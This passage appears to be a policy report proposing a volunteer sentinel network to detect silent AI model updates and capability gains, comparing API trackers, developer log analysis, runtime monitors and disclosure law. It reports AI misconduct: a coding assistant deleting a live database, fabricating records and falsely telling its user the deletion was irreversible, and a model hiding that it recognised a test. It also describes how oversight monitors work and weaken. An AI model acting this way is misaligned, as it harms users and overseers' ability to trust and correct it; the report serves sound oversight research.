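Definitions are a bigger problem for AI than for disease because an unexpected AI ability may not resemble any earlier one. New diseases often resemble old ones. Influenza and COVID-19 both cause fever and coughing, for example, so doctors looking for influenza also took swabs from people with COVID-19. However, members' logs cost little to store, and once somebody has described a new behaviour, analysts can search a year of logs in an afternoon.

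Drift is a worse problem when monitoring AI because AI products change so often, and a single unusual epidemic was enough to make Google's first model fail. There is also no established count of AI behaviour, comparable to CDC's count of patients, to check for the error.

Confirmatory tests are quick in computer security and slow in biology, but in both fields the model may disappear, possibly within a day, before anyone can test it. Swabs keep for months in a freezer, so researchers could go back to Seattle's January samples. Once a developer replaces a model, however, nobody outside the company can test the old version. The network would need to run its tests within hours or persuade developers to keep old versions available.

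Sharing warnings may be the hardest problem, because the people who hold them can have reasons to keep quiet. Burke and colleagues found in 2009 that many officials in countries that hosted American military laboratories feared that reporting cases would harm their economies. An AI company has a similar reason to keep quiet, since a warning could hurt its sales. Countries at least had an agreed system, because the International Health Regulations, a treaty that WHO administers, required each of them to name a contact who could speak to WHO directly. Mexico's contact used this channel within a day of WHO's request, but the three North American governments still took about another week to connect their cases.

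Zhang and colleagues mention a suggestion that governments report outbreaks more readily when they know that services such as HealthMap will soon reveal them anyway. If so, an independent panel might lead developers to disclose a dangerous gain sooner, even when the panel did not find it first.

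## Would automated tests or developers' own logs do better?

Instead of relying on a network of volunteers, outsiders can write a program that questions a model every hour. This avoids the risk that volunteers will lose interest or be influenced by the news. Developers can also search the conversations on their own servers, where they have far more than any panel could produce.

### Sending one letter every hour

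In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, as Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recount in *Test Before You Deploy*. The drop doesn't prove that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, because correct code would also fail to run if the model added a sentence of explanation to it.

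Comparisons like this take thousands of queries, so few people repeat them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day. The project stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues' own method uses just the letter "x" as its prompt. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before writing each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. The researchers send the letter, request a single token in reply, record these logarithms and repeat the request an hour later. Retraining a model usually alters all its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the prompt doesn't have to be related to the change.

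The figures vary a little even when the model stays the same, because the provider's computers process each request together with other people's. The method therefore compares averages from two sets of requests. If āᵢ is the mean log probability of token i in the earlier set and b̄ᵢ is its mean in the later set, the difference between the sets is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens that appear. To find out how large S could be by chance, the researchers mix the two sets, split them at random and calculate S again, many times over. If hardly any of these random splits gives a value as large as the real one, something has probably changed.

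The method could detect a single step of further training in small open models that the researchers had deliberately altered. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one model as one provider serves it. They compared each set of 24 hourly results with the 24 before it, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. A customer who pays a company to run an open-weight model can't see exactly what the company is running.

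Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one of the 37 looks harmless. On a model served by Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because Chutes had altered how its software converts tokens into text.

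The method works only where a provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 23% of the 710 endpoints that answered returned them. The tracking overlapped with the Claude bugs of August 2025, but Anthropic was not among the ten providers tracked. Providers can also block the method. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ended one-token requests there.

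### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

A newer method needs no log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely replies. They rely on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. If the model's scores for its top two tokens differ by d, and no other token comes close, the leading token has probability

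1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

at temperature T. Suppose that an update separates two tied tokens by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leader's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take an enormous number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so the other reply practically disappears.

The researchers find such prompts by trial and error. They send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that don't always get the same reply. This worked on about three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched. To check for a change, they send five of these prompts three times each. If a prompt has two equally likely replies, all three tries will match by chance a quarter of the time. That will happen for all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000 if the model hasn't changed, but it usually happens if the model has.

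Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best earlier method that also used only the model's replies cost $67 for similar accuracy.

In a field trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed that one of these occurred because the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The researchers counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so an alarm that used the same rule would be slow. They also searched only cheap endpoints, so the trial provides little evidence about frontier models. The method failed on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, which included the first token of output.

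### What kind of change was it?

These trackers can show that something changed and roughly when, but not whether the change is dangerous. Chishti and colleagues point out that an outsider who sees different behaviour can't easily tell whether the cause is new weights, new safety rules, a change in the serving system or ordinary randomness. In their small trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced update, but a single failure could easily be chance.

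The trackers can also miss changes to the finished product. All three Claude Code changes of spring 2026 left the underlying API untouched, so a tracker that queried the API would have missed them. It would probably also have missed three incidents in 2025 in which someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's model, on the social network X.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Kaplan tries to measure the direction in which a model's dispositions have shifted. Dispositions are stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Thirty questions test whether a model turns down chances to gain more resources than its task needs, and another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings. Another 35 prompts are harmful requests that the model should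 refuse. A second AI model classifies the answers.

Every model answers the whole set twice, which shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. For the questions about resources, the two runs of the same model differed significantly in 2 of 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce. Kaplan reports that the smallest change the instrument would detect 80% of the time ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points for the questions about resources, and from 11 to 23 points for harmful requests.

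Kaplan created drift of a known strength by training a small open model on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that contained subtly harmful advice. The table shows how many percentage points the share of good answers to the resource questions changed, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
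| Model reasons before answering | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

A tester who left reasoning on would have passed the model trained on 75% harmful advice, even though its answers were 30 points worse with reasoning off. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so Kaplan recommends testing both ways. A panel whose members use different settings would cover some of these differences without planning to.

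Kaplan's instrument comes closer to measuring danger than a tracker does, but it measures only tendencies that someone thought to ask about, not the model's capabilities. He tested it on two small models he had altered himself, not on a provider's real updates. There is some evidence that real products drift this way too. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

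### Searching millions of conversations

Anthropic has a system called Clio for studying how people use Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model first summarises each conversation, for instance by stating the task the user wanted done. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Analysts can then explore the groups without reading any conversations. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio's results matched the true categories 94% of the time. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

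Clio starts from the conversations rather than a list of known dangers, so it can find things nobody expected, including patterns that no single user could see. In one case, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a group of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Its staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had done so, to look for problems they had not foreseen. They used the results to refine their safeguards and act against some accounts. But these cases concern what people did with Claude, and in none of them did Anthropic discover that Claude had gained an ability or changed its behaviour.

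Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, because it finds only patterns that many conversations share. To protect privacy, it normally discards small groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how Clio's summaries might leak private information, gives the example of discarding groups with fewer than 50 conversations. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a million conversations would contain about ten cases, too few to meet that minimum. Analysts would need about five million conversations, at a cost of about $2,400, to expect 50 cases. Even then, if Clio grouped the conversations by topic, the cases might be scattered among dozens of groups. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum group size, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

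Clio's published results leave out business customers. Safety investigations using Clio include some API traffic but exclude certain customers, such as trusted organisations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data.

Developers can also replay real conversations with a different model and compare the answers, which no panel could do on the same scale. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a summary of recent research, reports that this method measures misbehaviour more accurately.

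### Monitors that run while the model works

Developers also run monitors that check individual actions, so a single case can raise an alarm. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring of the company's internal traffic. Probes read the model's internal activity, a second model reviews the first model's actions, an AI agent investigates, and people respond. OpenAI published it three months after the Hugging Face break-in, which the company's earlier monitoring had been slow to catch.

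Many monitors read what a model writes, including its reasoning, but this may become less effective. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. His team is therefore working more on reading models' internal activity directly. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating this activity into text, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

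Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a tool of this kind in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activity. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so, which a user could not have known from the answer alone.

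Developers therefore have a large advantage over a user network in detecting hidden behaviour, although it is hard to say how well their monitors work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### What can outsiders verify?

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies. It plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessors'. Without such evaluators, the public learns what a developer's monitors have found only if the developer publishes it. Anthropic's *Alignment* page, for example, lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude in tests and internal use, but readers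 can't tell what such a report leaves out.

Outsiders can't even confirm that a published safety test describes the model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies on how openly they document their models and later changes to them. Its Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, has 29 questions worth a total of 37 points. The mean score was 16.4 (44%), and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

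| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Give models dated or numbered versions in the API | 9 |
| Publish safety results as figures | 7 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 |
| Name the exact version they tested | 1 |
| Let an outsider verify that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

OpenAI's forty-page safety report on GPT-5 uses general model names such as "gpt-5-thinking" and doesn't specify which of the dated versions in the API produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running.

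The hosting company Replicate shows that better practice is technically possible. It labels each model with a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator who notes the code can later check whether the model has changed.

One person did the scoring, though a co-author then checked the evidence. The scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a low score doesn't mean a company changes its models often. Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when companies should have to disclose a change.

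Contracts restrict outside testing as well. Six of the nine companies forbid benchmarking or have clauses against competing products that could cover it. Cohere came second on the scorecard but bans benchmarking outright. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access in July 2025 under a competition clause, press reports named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Members of a user network could report on their ordinary work with little risk of breaking such terms, but asking 500 of them to run the same fixed tasks might count as benchmarking.

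### How the three approaches compare

The figures for the user network come from the earlier worked examples of a 500-member panel.

| | Automated tests from outside | Developers' own logs | User network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Many models, but few prompts, and often not the finished product | Most use of one company's models | Several companies' products, but only about 20,000 conversations a week |
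| Speed | About a day for log probabilities; at least four days under the rule in the near-tie trial | Immediate for live monitors, slower for Clio | Same day for a striking result, weeks for a small change in a rate |
| Specificity | Unmeasured in the field, because nobody knows which changes were real | Mostly unpublished | No alarm in about 70% of quiet weeks with 50 types of report; higher after a confirmatory test |
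| Independence | High, if providers allow the tests | Low, unless outside evaluators have access | High, if developers neither choose nor pay the members |
| Ability to notice the unforeseen | Can detect an unexpected change but not explain it | Good for common patterns, poor for rare ones | Good for surprises that members can see, poor for hidden behaviour |

Recruiting people just to find out whether a model has changed would be wasteful, since a tracker can do that for a few dollars a year or less. Developers are also much better placed than users to count how often a known behaviour occurs. A user network mainly adds knowledge of what the user was trying to do, whether it worked and whether earlier models could do it. When Claude solved Donald Knuth's problem, the conversation might have looked like ordinary mathematics to anyone but Knuth.

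Users can also discover an ability in a model that has not changed. When a blogger found a prompt that made GPT-4o good at chess, a tracker would have missed it, because only the prompt was new. OpenAI's logs would have contained the games, but somebody would have had to look for them. A panel whose members use several companies' models could also try the same prompt on each model, while each developer's logs cover only its own models.

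A network would work better with a tracker, which can reveal when an undisclosed update happened. In the earlier example with 50 types of report, an alarm set at 17 reports would produce about 70 false alarms a year. The network could instead use that threshold only in the week after a tracker flagged a change, and use the stricter threshold of 19 the rest of the time. In the log-probability trial, the tracker flagged a change about 0.86 times a year per endpoint. At that rate, the looser threshold would produce only one or two false alarms a year for each model. In the week after an update, it would catch a doubling of reports 78% of the time, compared with 62% for the stricter threshold.

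## Who would run the network and act on its alarms?

A tracker and a panel can together show that a hosted model has changed, but only the developer can quickly fix it. If the developer also ran the network, its staff could act on an alarm the same day. They could also dismiss it, as OpenAI did when it trusted its figures over its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Anyone else running the network would be freer to speak out but would have to persuade the developer to act.

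### A developer, a government or an independent body?

Dai and colleagues weigh a similar choice for public reporting about AI. A developer knows when it shipped each update and can quickly gather more data to check a report. An outside organisation has little information beyond the reports and can't fix the product, but it can pressure the company through the press or the courts.

| Host | Access to logs | Independence | Members' trust | Power to act |
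|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full, but only for its own models | Low | Members may doubt that it will publish bad news | Can change the model within hours |
| Government institute | Whatever developers agree to share | From companies, but not from politics | Some people won't send a government their transcripts | Mostly persuasion, unless a law gives it more |
| Independent body | Only what members supply | High, if its funding is secure | Probably the highest, once it has a record | Publicity |

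A government institute is the best place for dangerous tests. The UK AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, and a government can arrange a biology experiment that a charity could not safely attempt. But governments often depend on developers' goodwill. A US executive order of June 2026 lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, though Newsday (2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House to publish the framework behind the order, which was still confidential. Volunteers may hesitate to send reports into a process they can't inspect. A government might also prefer to keep a new hacking ability secret so its own agencies could use it.

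An independent body's main weakness is funding. Dai and colleagues note that foundations pay for many outside audits and that many auditors shut down. Such bodies also vary in influence. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used volunteers' data to show that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result. By contrast, FairFare, which collects data on what rideshare drivers earn, directly affected legislation.

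The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975 and handed the collection of reports to NASA the next year, because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA still funds the programme. Similarly, an independent body could recruit the AI panel and keep the list of members, while a government institute ran the hazardous tests and developers supplied dates and version numbers. Governments or developers could fund the body for several years at a time, on terms that prevented them from withdrawing the money after an unwelcome alarm.

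### Privacy and confidential work

A member can agree to share her own conversations with a model, but she cannot consent for the clients or patients she discusses in them. The network should therefore leave transcripts on members' computers by default. Software there could count hours of use, search for known signs of trouble and send in only the totals. If a report looked serious, an analyst could ask for a short excerpt, and the member could remove names before sending it.

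Members would still need to keep their own records for a while. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) warns that by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". Ninety days would be long enough to investigate most alarms, and the software could then delete any records not part of an open case.

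Some lawyers and doctors could not share even an edited excerpt. Their employers could run a small internal panel and share only counts outside the organization. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects clinicians' notes on faults in an AI tool for writing up appointments. As a customer, the hospital system can influence the tool's development, and it can tell staff how to use the tool. If a hospital or law firm noticed something alarming, its staff could write a fictional case with the same structure and give it to the network to test.

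### Pay, blame and feedback

Dai and colleagues list, as one option, paying people for reports that turn out to reflect a real problem. A sentinel network should avoid this, because members would earn nothing for the zero reports the method depends on. It could instead pay the same small fee for every form that arrives on time. If 500 members filled in the form each week, at 15 minutes each and $50 an hour, the fees would come to about $325,000 a year. Staff, testing and specialists' time would cost extra.

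Members also need protection from blame. Someone who discovers a dangerous ability may have bypassed a safety filter or broken an employer's rules on AI. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime, and NASA removes names before it shares reports. Pilots have kept using NASA's reporting programme for half a century, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the protection is the reason, since pilots also have a strong professional interest in safety.

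A network can hide members' names from their employers, but it can't stop a developer from closing an account. It would need developers to promise in writing not to revoke a member's access over a prompt report made in good faith. Employees who acted as sentinels inside a developer would also need legal protection, and Bommasani and colleagues recommended clear safeguards for whistleblowers.

Feedback matters too, because people who never hear what became of their reports have little reason to send more. The network could tell each member the outcome of their reports and publish a monthly bulletin, as NASA does for pilots. However, feedback does not guarantee continued participation. The staff of Ghana's sentinel sites were satisfied with the feedback they received, but the sites still fell far short of their quotas.

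### False reports and special treatment

Open reporting channels are vulnerable to what Dai and colleagues call "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews. A recruited panel is harder to flood because each member can report only once, but a small group could still set off an alarm. If members of a 500-person panel normally send ten reports of some type each week and the alarm sounds at 19, nine people acting together, less than 2% of the panel, could trigger it in an average week.

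Checking identities at recruitment would make such a plot harder. The better safeguard is to treat an alarm as a reason to try to reproduce the behaviour, never as proof of it. A false report would then waste a day of an analyst's time but would not shut down a product. Members and staff might also try to profit by selling a listed company's shares before an alarm became public. The network should forbid this, as employers in finance do.

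Developers could cheat as well, by recognising members and giving them a better or more cautious version of the model. Members would be easy to identify if they all submitted the same test prompts, so they should reword shared tasks, use their own accounts and pay the normal price. As a check, staff could run the same tasks through newly opened accounts that the developer has no reason to link with the network. If each group of accounts ran 1,000 tasks, chance alone would produce a gap of six percentage points or more between their results less than 1% of the time. A real gap might still have an innocent cause, such as a staged release that had reached only some accounts.

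Members who get early access can't be anonymous to the developer, because it has to know whom it is letting in. The network would therefore need to keep these members separate from the anonymous ones and compare the two groups' results after release.

### Restrictive terms and hazardous reports

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance, because most of the developers they examined have terms that could forbid benchmarking. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a set period.

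The EU's code already gives some testers narrower protection. Companies that sign it promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, who must follow certain rules, and not to delay their findings by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. Ordinary members of the network would not qualify, but the network could apply on behalf of a small team of its own testers, give that team the fixed tasks, and ask the other members to report only on their normal work.

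Some reports would themselves be dangerous. A member who received usable instructions for making a toxin should stop, leave the instructions out of the form, record the session's identifier and call a named specialist. Analysts can make their first decision without the details, as they can with software flaws. Detailed evidence should go to the government institute, because a central store of dangerous transcripts would attract thieves.

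Criminals can also learn from a public alarm which model to try. The network could at first announce only that it had raised an alarm about, say, cybersecurity, and name the model after the developer had restricted it. It should set a deadline for naming the model, or a developer could keep the name secret by never responding.

### Would any law make a developer answer?

No current law or commitment specifically requires a developer to respond to a sentinel alarm. The EU comes closest. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the code of practice is a voluntary way to comply, as *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs* explains.

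The code requires companies to monitor their models after release for information about capabilities and tendencies. It lists eleven example methods, starting with end-user feedback and including anonymous reporting channels and incident forms. Companies must consider the list but don't have to use any particular method, so they could comply without listening to a panel.

Other parts of the code could oblige a company to act on an alarm, though the company itself judges whether they apply. It must reassess its safety framework if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate, for instance because a model's capabilities have materially changed. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must take appropriate measures, which may include restricting or recalling the model.

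The code's most useful provision for a sentinel network requires companies, when they identify risks, to take account of information from the EU's AI Office, its scientific panel or other initiatives that the office has endorsed for this purpose. If the office endorsed a sentinel network, companies would have to consider the network's warnings but would not have to reply. Without an endorsement, the network could take its evidence to the scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a formal alert. The office can then demand information from the developer or run its own evaluation of the model.

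The rules on incidents mostly apply after harm has occurred. Under the AI Act, a serious incident must have led to harm such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Discovering that a model could now cause such harm does not count. Samwald and colleagues do accept near misses as possible grounds for reassessing a framework. They also state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

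California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Most of the law's categories require actual harm. The exception is a model that, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law also provides a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. A sentinel network could use it, but the developer would not have to respond to the network.

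The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and supervision by the board. The six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. An auditor could still help a network if its contract required it to check how the company had handled outside warnings.

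Even a legal duty to reply might achieve little. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau keeps a database of customers' complaints and passes them to banks, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from the database, and they attribute this to its focus on settling complaints one by one. Researchers found troubling patterns when they analysed the complaints together. A duty for AI developers should therefore apply to a confirmed alarm based on many reports or a reproducible demonstration. The developer would have to disclose what it had tested, what it found and what it would do.

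### Deciding in advance what counts

Intelligence agencies have long used a method called indications and warning to watch for threats such as missile launches. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, applies it to the danger that people will lose control of an AI system. An indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it has happened. Organisations choose the indicators and script their responses beforehand, so they don't have to argue during a crisis about what to do.

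The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift. A sentinel network could use them as headings on its form. It would have to add headings for capability gains, such as "found a serious flaw in widely used software with little help", because a model can become better at hacking while remaining fully under its user's control. It would also need a heading for anything that fits none of these.

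The method rates warnings from level 0 to level 5. At level 1, indications appear only in research. At level 2, isolated incidents occur in real use, and at level 3, several incidents show a consistent pattern. The signs of level 4 are widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally failed.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say where the world now stands on their scale, but one of their examples shows three of the four signs of level 4. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the deletion could not be undone. The researchers interpret this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. Because one contained accident can show most of the signs of level 4, the scale is a poor measure of AI as a whole. It would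 work better for individual alarms, where the network could use it to decide how urgently to treat each one.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a complementary system under which developers would know when a change creates a duty. They suggest three triggers, because current rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining them.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Developer's duty | What a sentinel might notice |
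|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on benchmarks or in refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Full re-evaluation | The new version can break into a test server and the old one could not |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a set limit | Updated documentation | The model agrees with bad ideas more often than last month |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, safety filters, tools or similar parts | A logged disclosure within a fixed period | Replies became shorter overnight |

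The component trigger would have covered the length limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026, giving outsiders a date to compare with their complaints. But a company can't disclose a bug it doesn't know about, such as the one that deleted Claude's reasoning. The drift trigger might have caught that bug, but only if the test prompts had included sessions left idle for more than an hour.

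Developers might also tune their models to the test prompts, and the tests could then miss changes in behaviour elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. Members' ordinary work would also help catch such changes, since no developer could prepare for all of it.

The triggers also have a gap that matters for a sentinel network. They apply only to changes a developer makes after release, so a new way of prompting an unchanged model, like the one that made GPT-4o good at chess, would not set them off. People would need a warning just as much if the hidden ability were dangerous, so the capability trigger should cover newly discovered abilities as well as new ones.

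### A ladder of response

With indicators and triggers agreed, a network could handle alarms in six steps. The time limits below are illustrative.

| Step | When to take it | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Any report arrives | Member and software | Same day |
| Reproduce | A threshold is crossed, or one report is striking | Analysts and a few other members | One day |
| Run a targeted evaluation | The behaviour recurs, or would be too dangerous to reproduce informally | The network's testers, or a government institute for hazardous work | Three days |
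| Notify the developer | At once for a plausible and dangerous gain; otherwise after the evaluation | The network | Reply within two days |
| Notify government | The danger is serious, or the developer has not replied | The network | Same day |
| Restrict or roll back | Waiting would probably cost more than acting | The developer, or a regulator with the legal power | Hours for a reversible step |

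The steps need not always follow in this order. Suppose a security specialist reports one morning that a new model has written a working attack on a common web server, and that the previous model failed on the same code. By evening, two other specialists have tested both models on a practice program with planted flaws, and only the new model has succeeded. That night, the network should send the developer, the server's maintainers and the government institute the evidence so far and an estimate of how likely it is to hold up. The full evaluation can run while the developer limits the feature for new accounts.

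The developer would find the notice harder to dismiss if it cited the company's own safety policy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks that describe the tests and safeguards they intend to use as their models become more capable. If the evaluation suggested that a model had passed a threshold in one of these frameworks, the network could ask the company to confirm or rebut that finding.

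Some harm would happen before anyone could act on an alarm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that AI systems can act more quickly than people can respond, and that a system showing level 4 behaviour may already be in use at scale. A developer would need to decide in advance which features its staff on duty could switch off without asking anyone.

The network would have no power to enforce a deadline, but it could put public pressure on developers to respond. Each month it could publish how many alarms it had sent to each developer, how many the developer had answered and how long the answers took. These figures would reveal nothing dangerous, and customers, auditors and regulators could use them. The network should also publish how many of its alarms turned out to be false, because developers would have good reason to ignore a network whose alarms were usually wrong.
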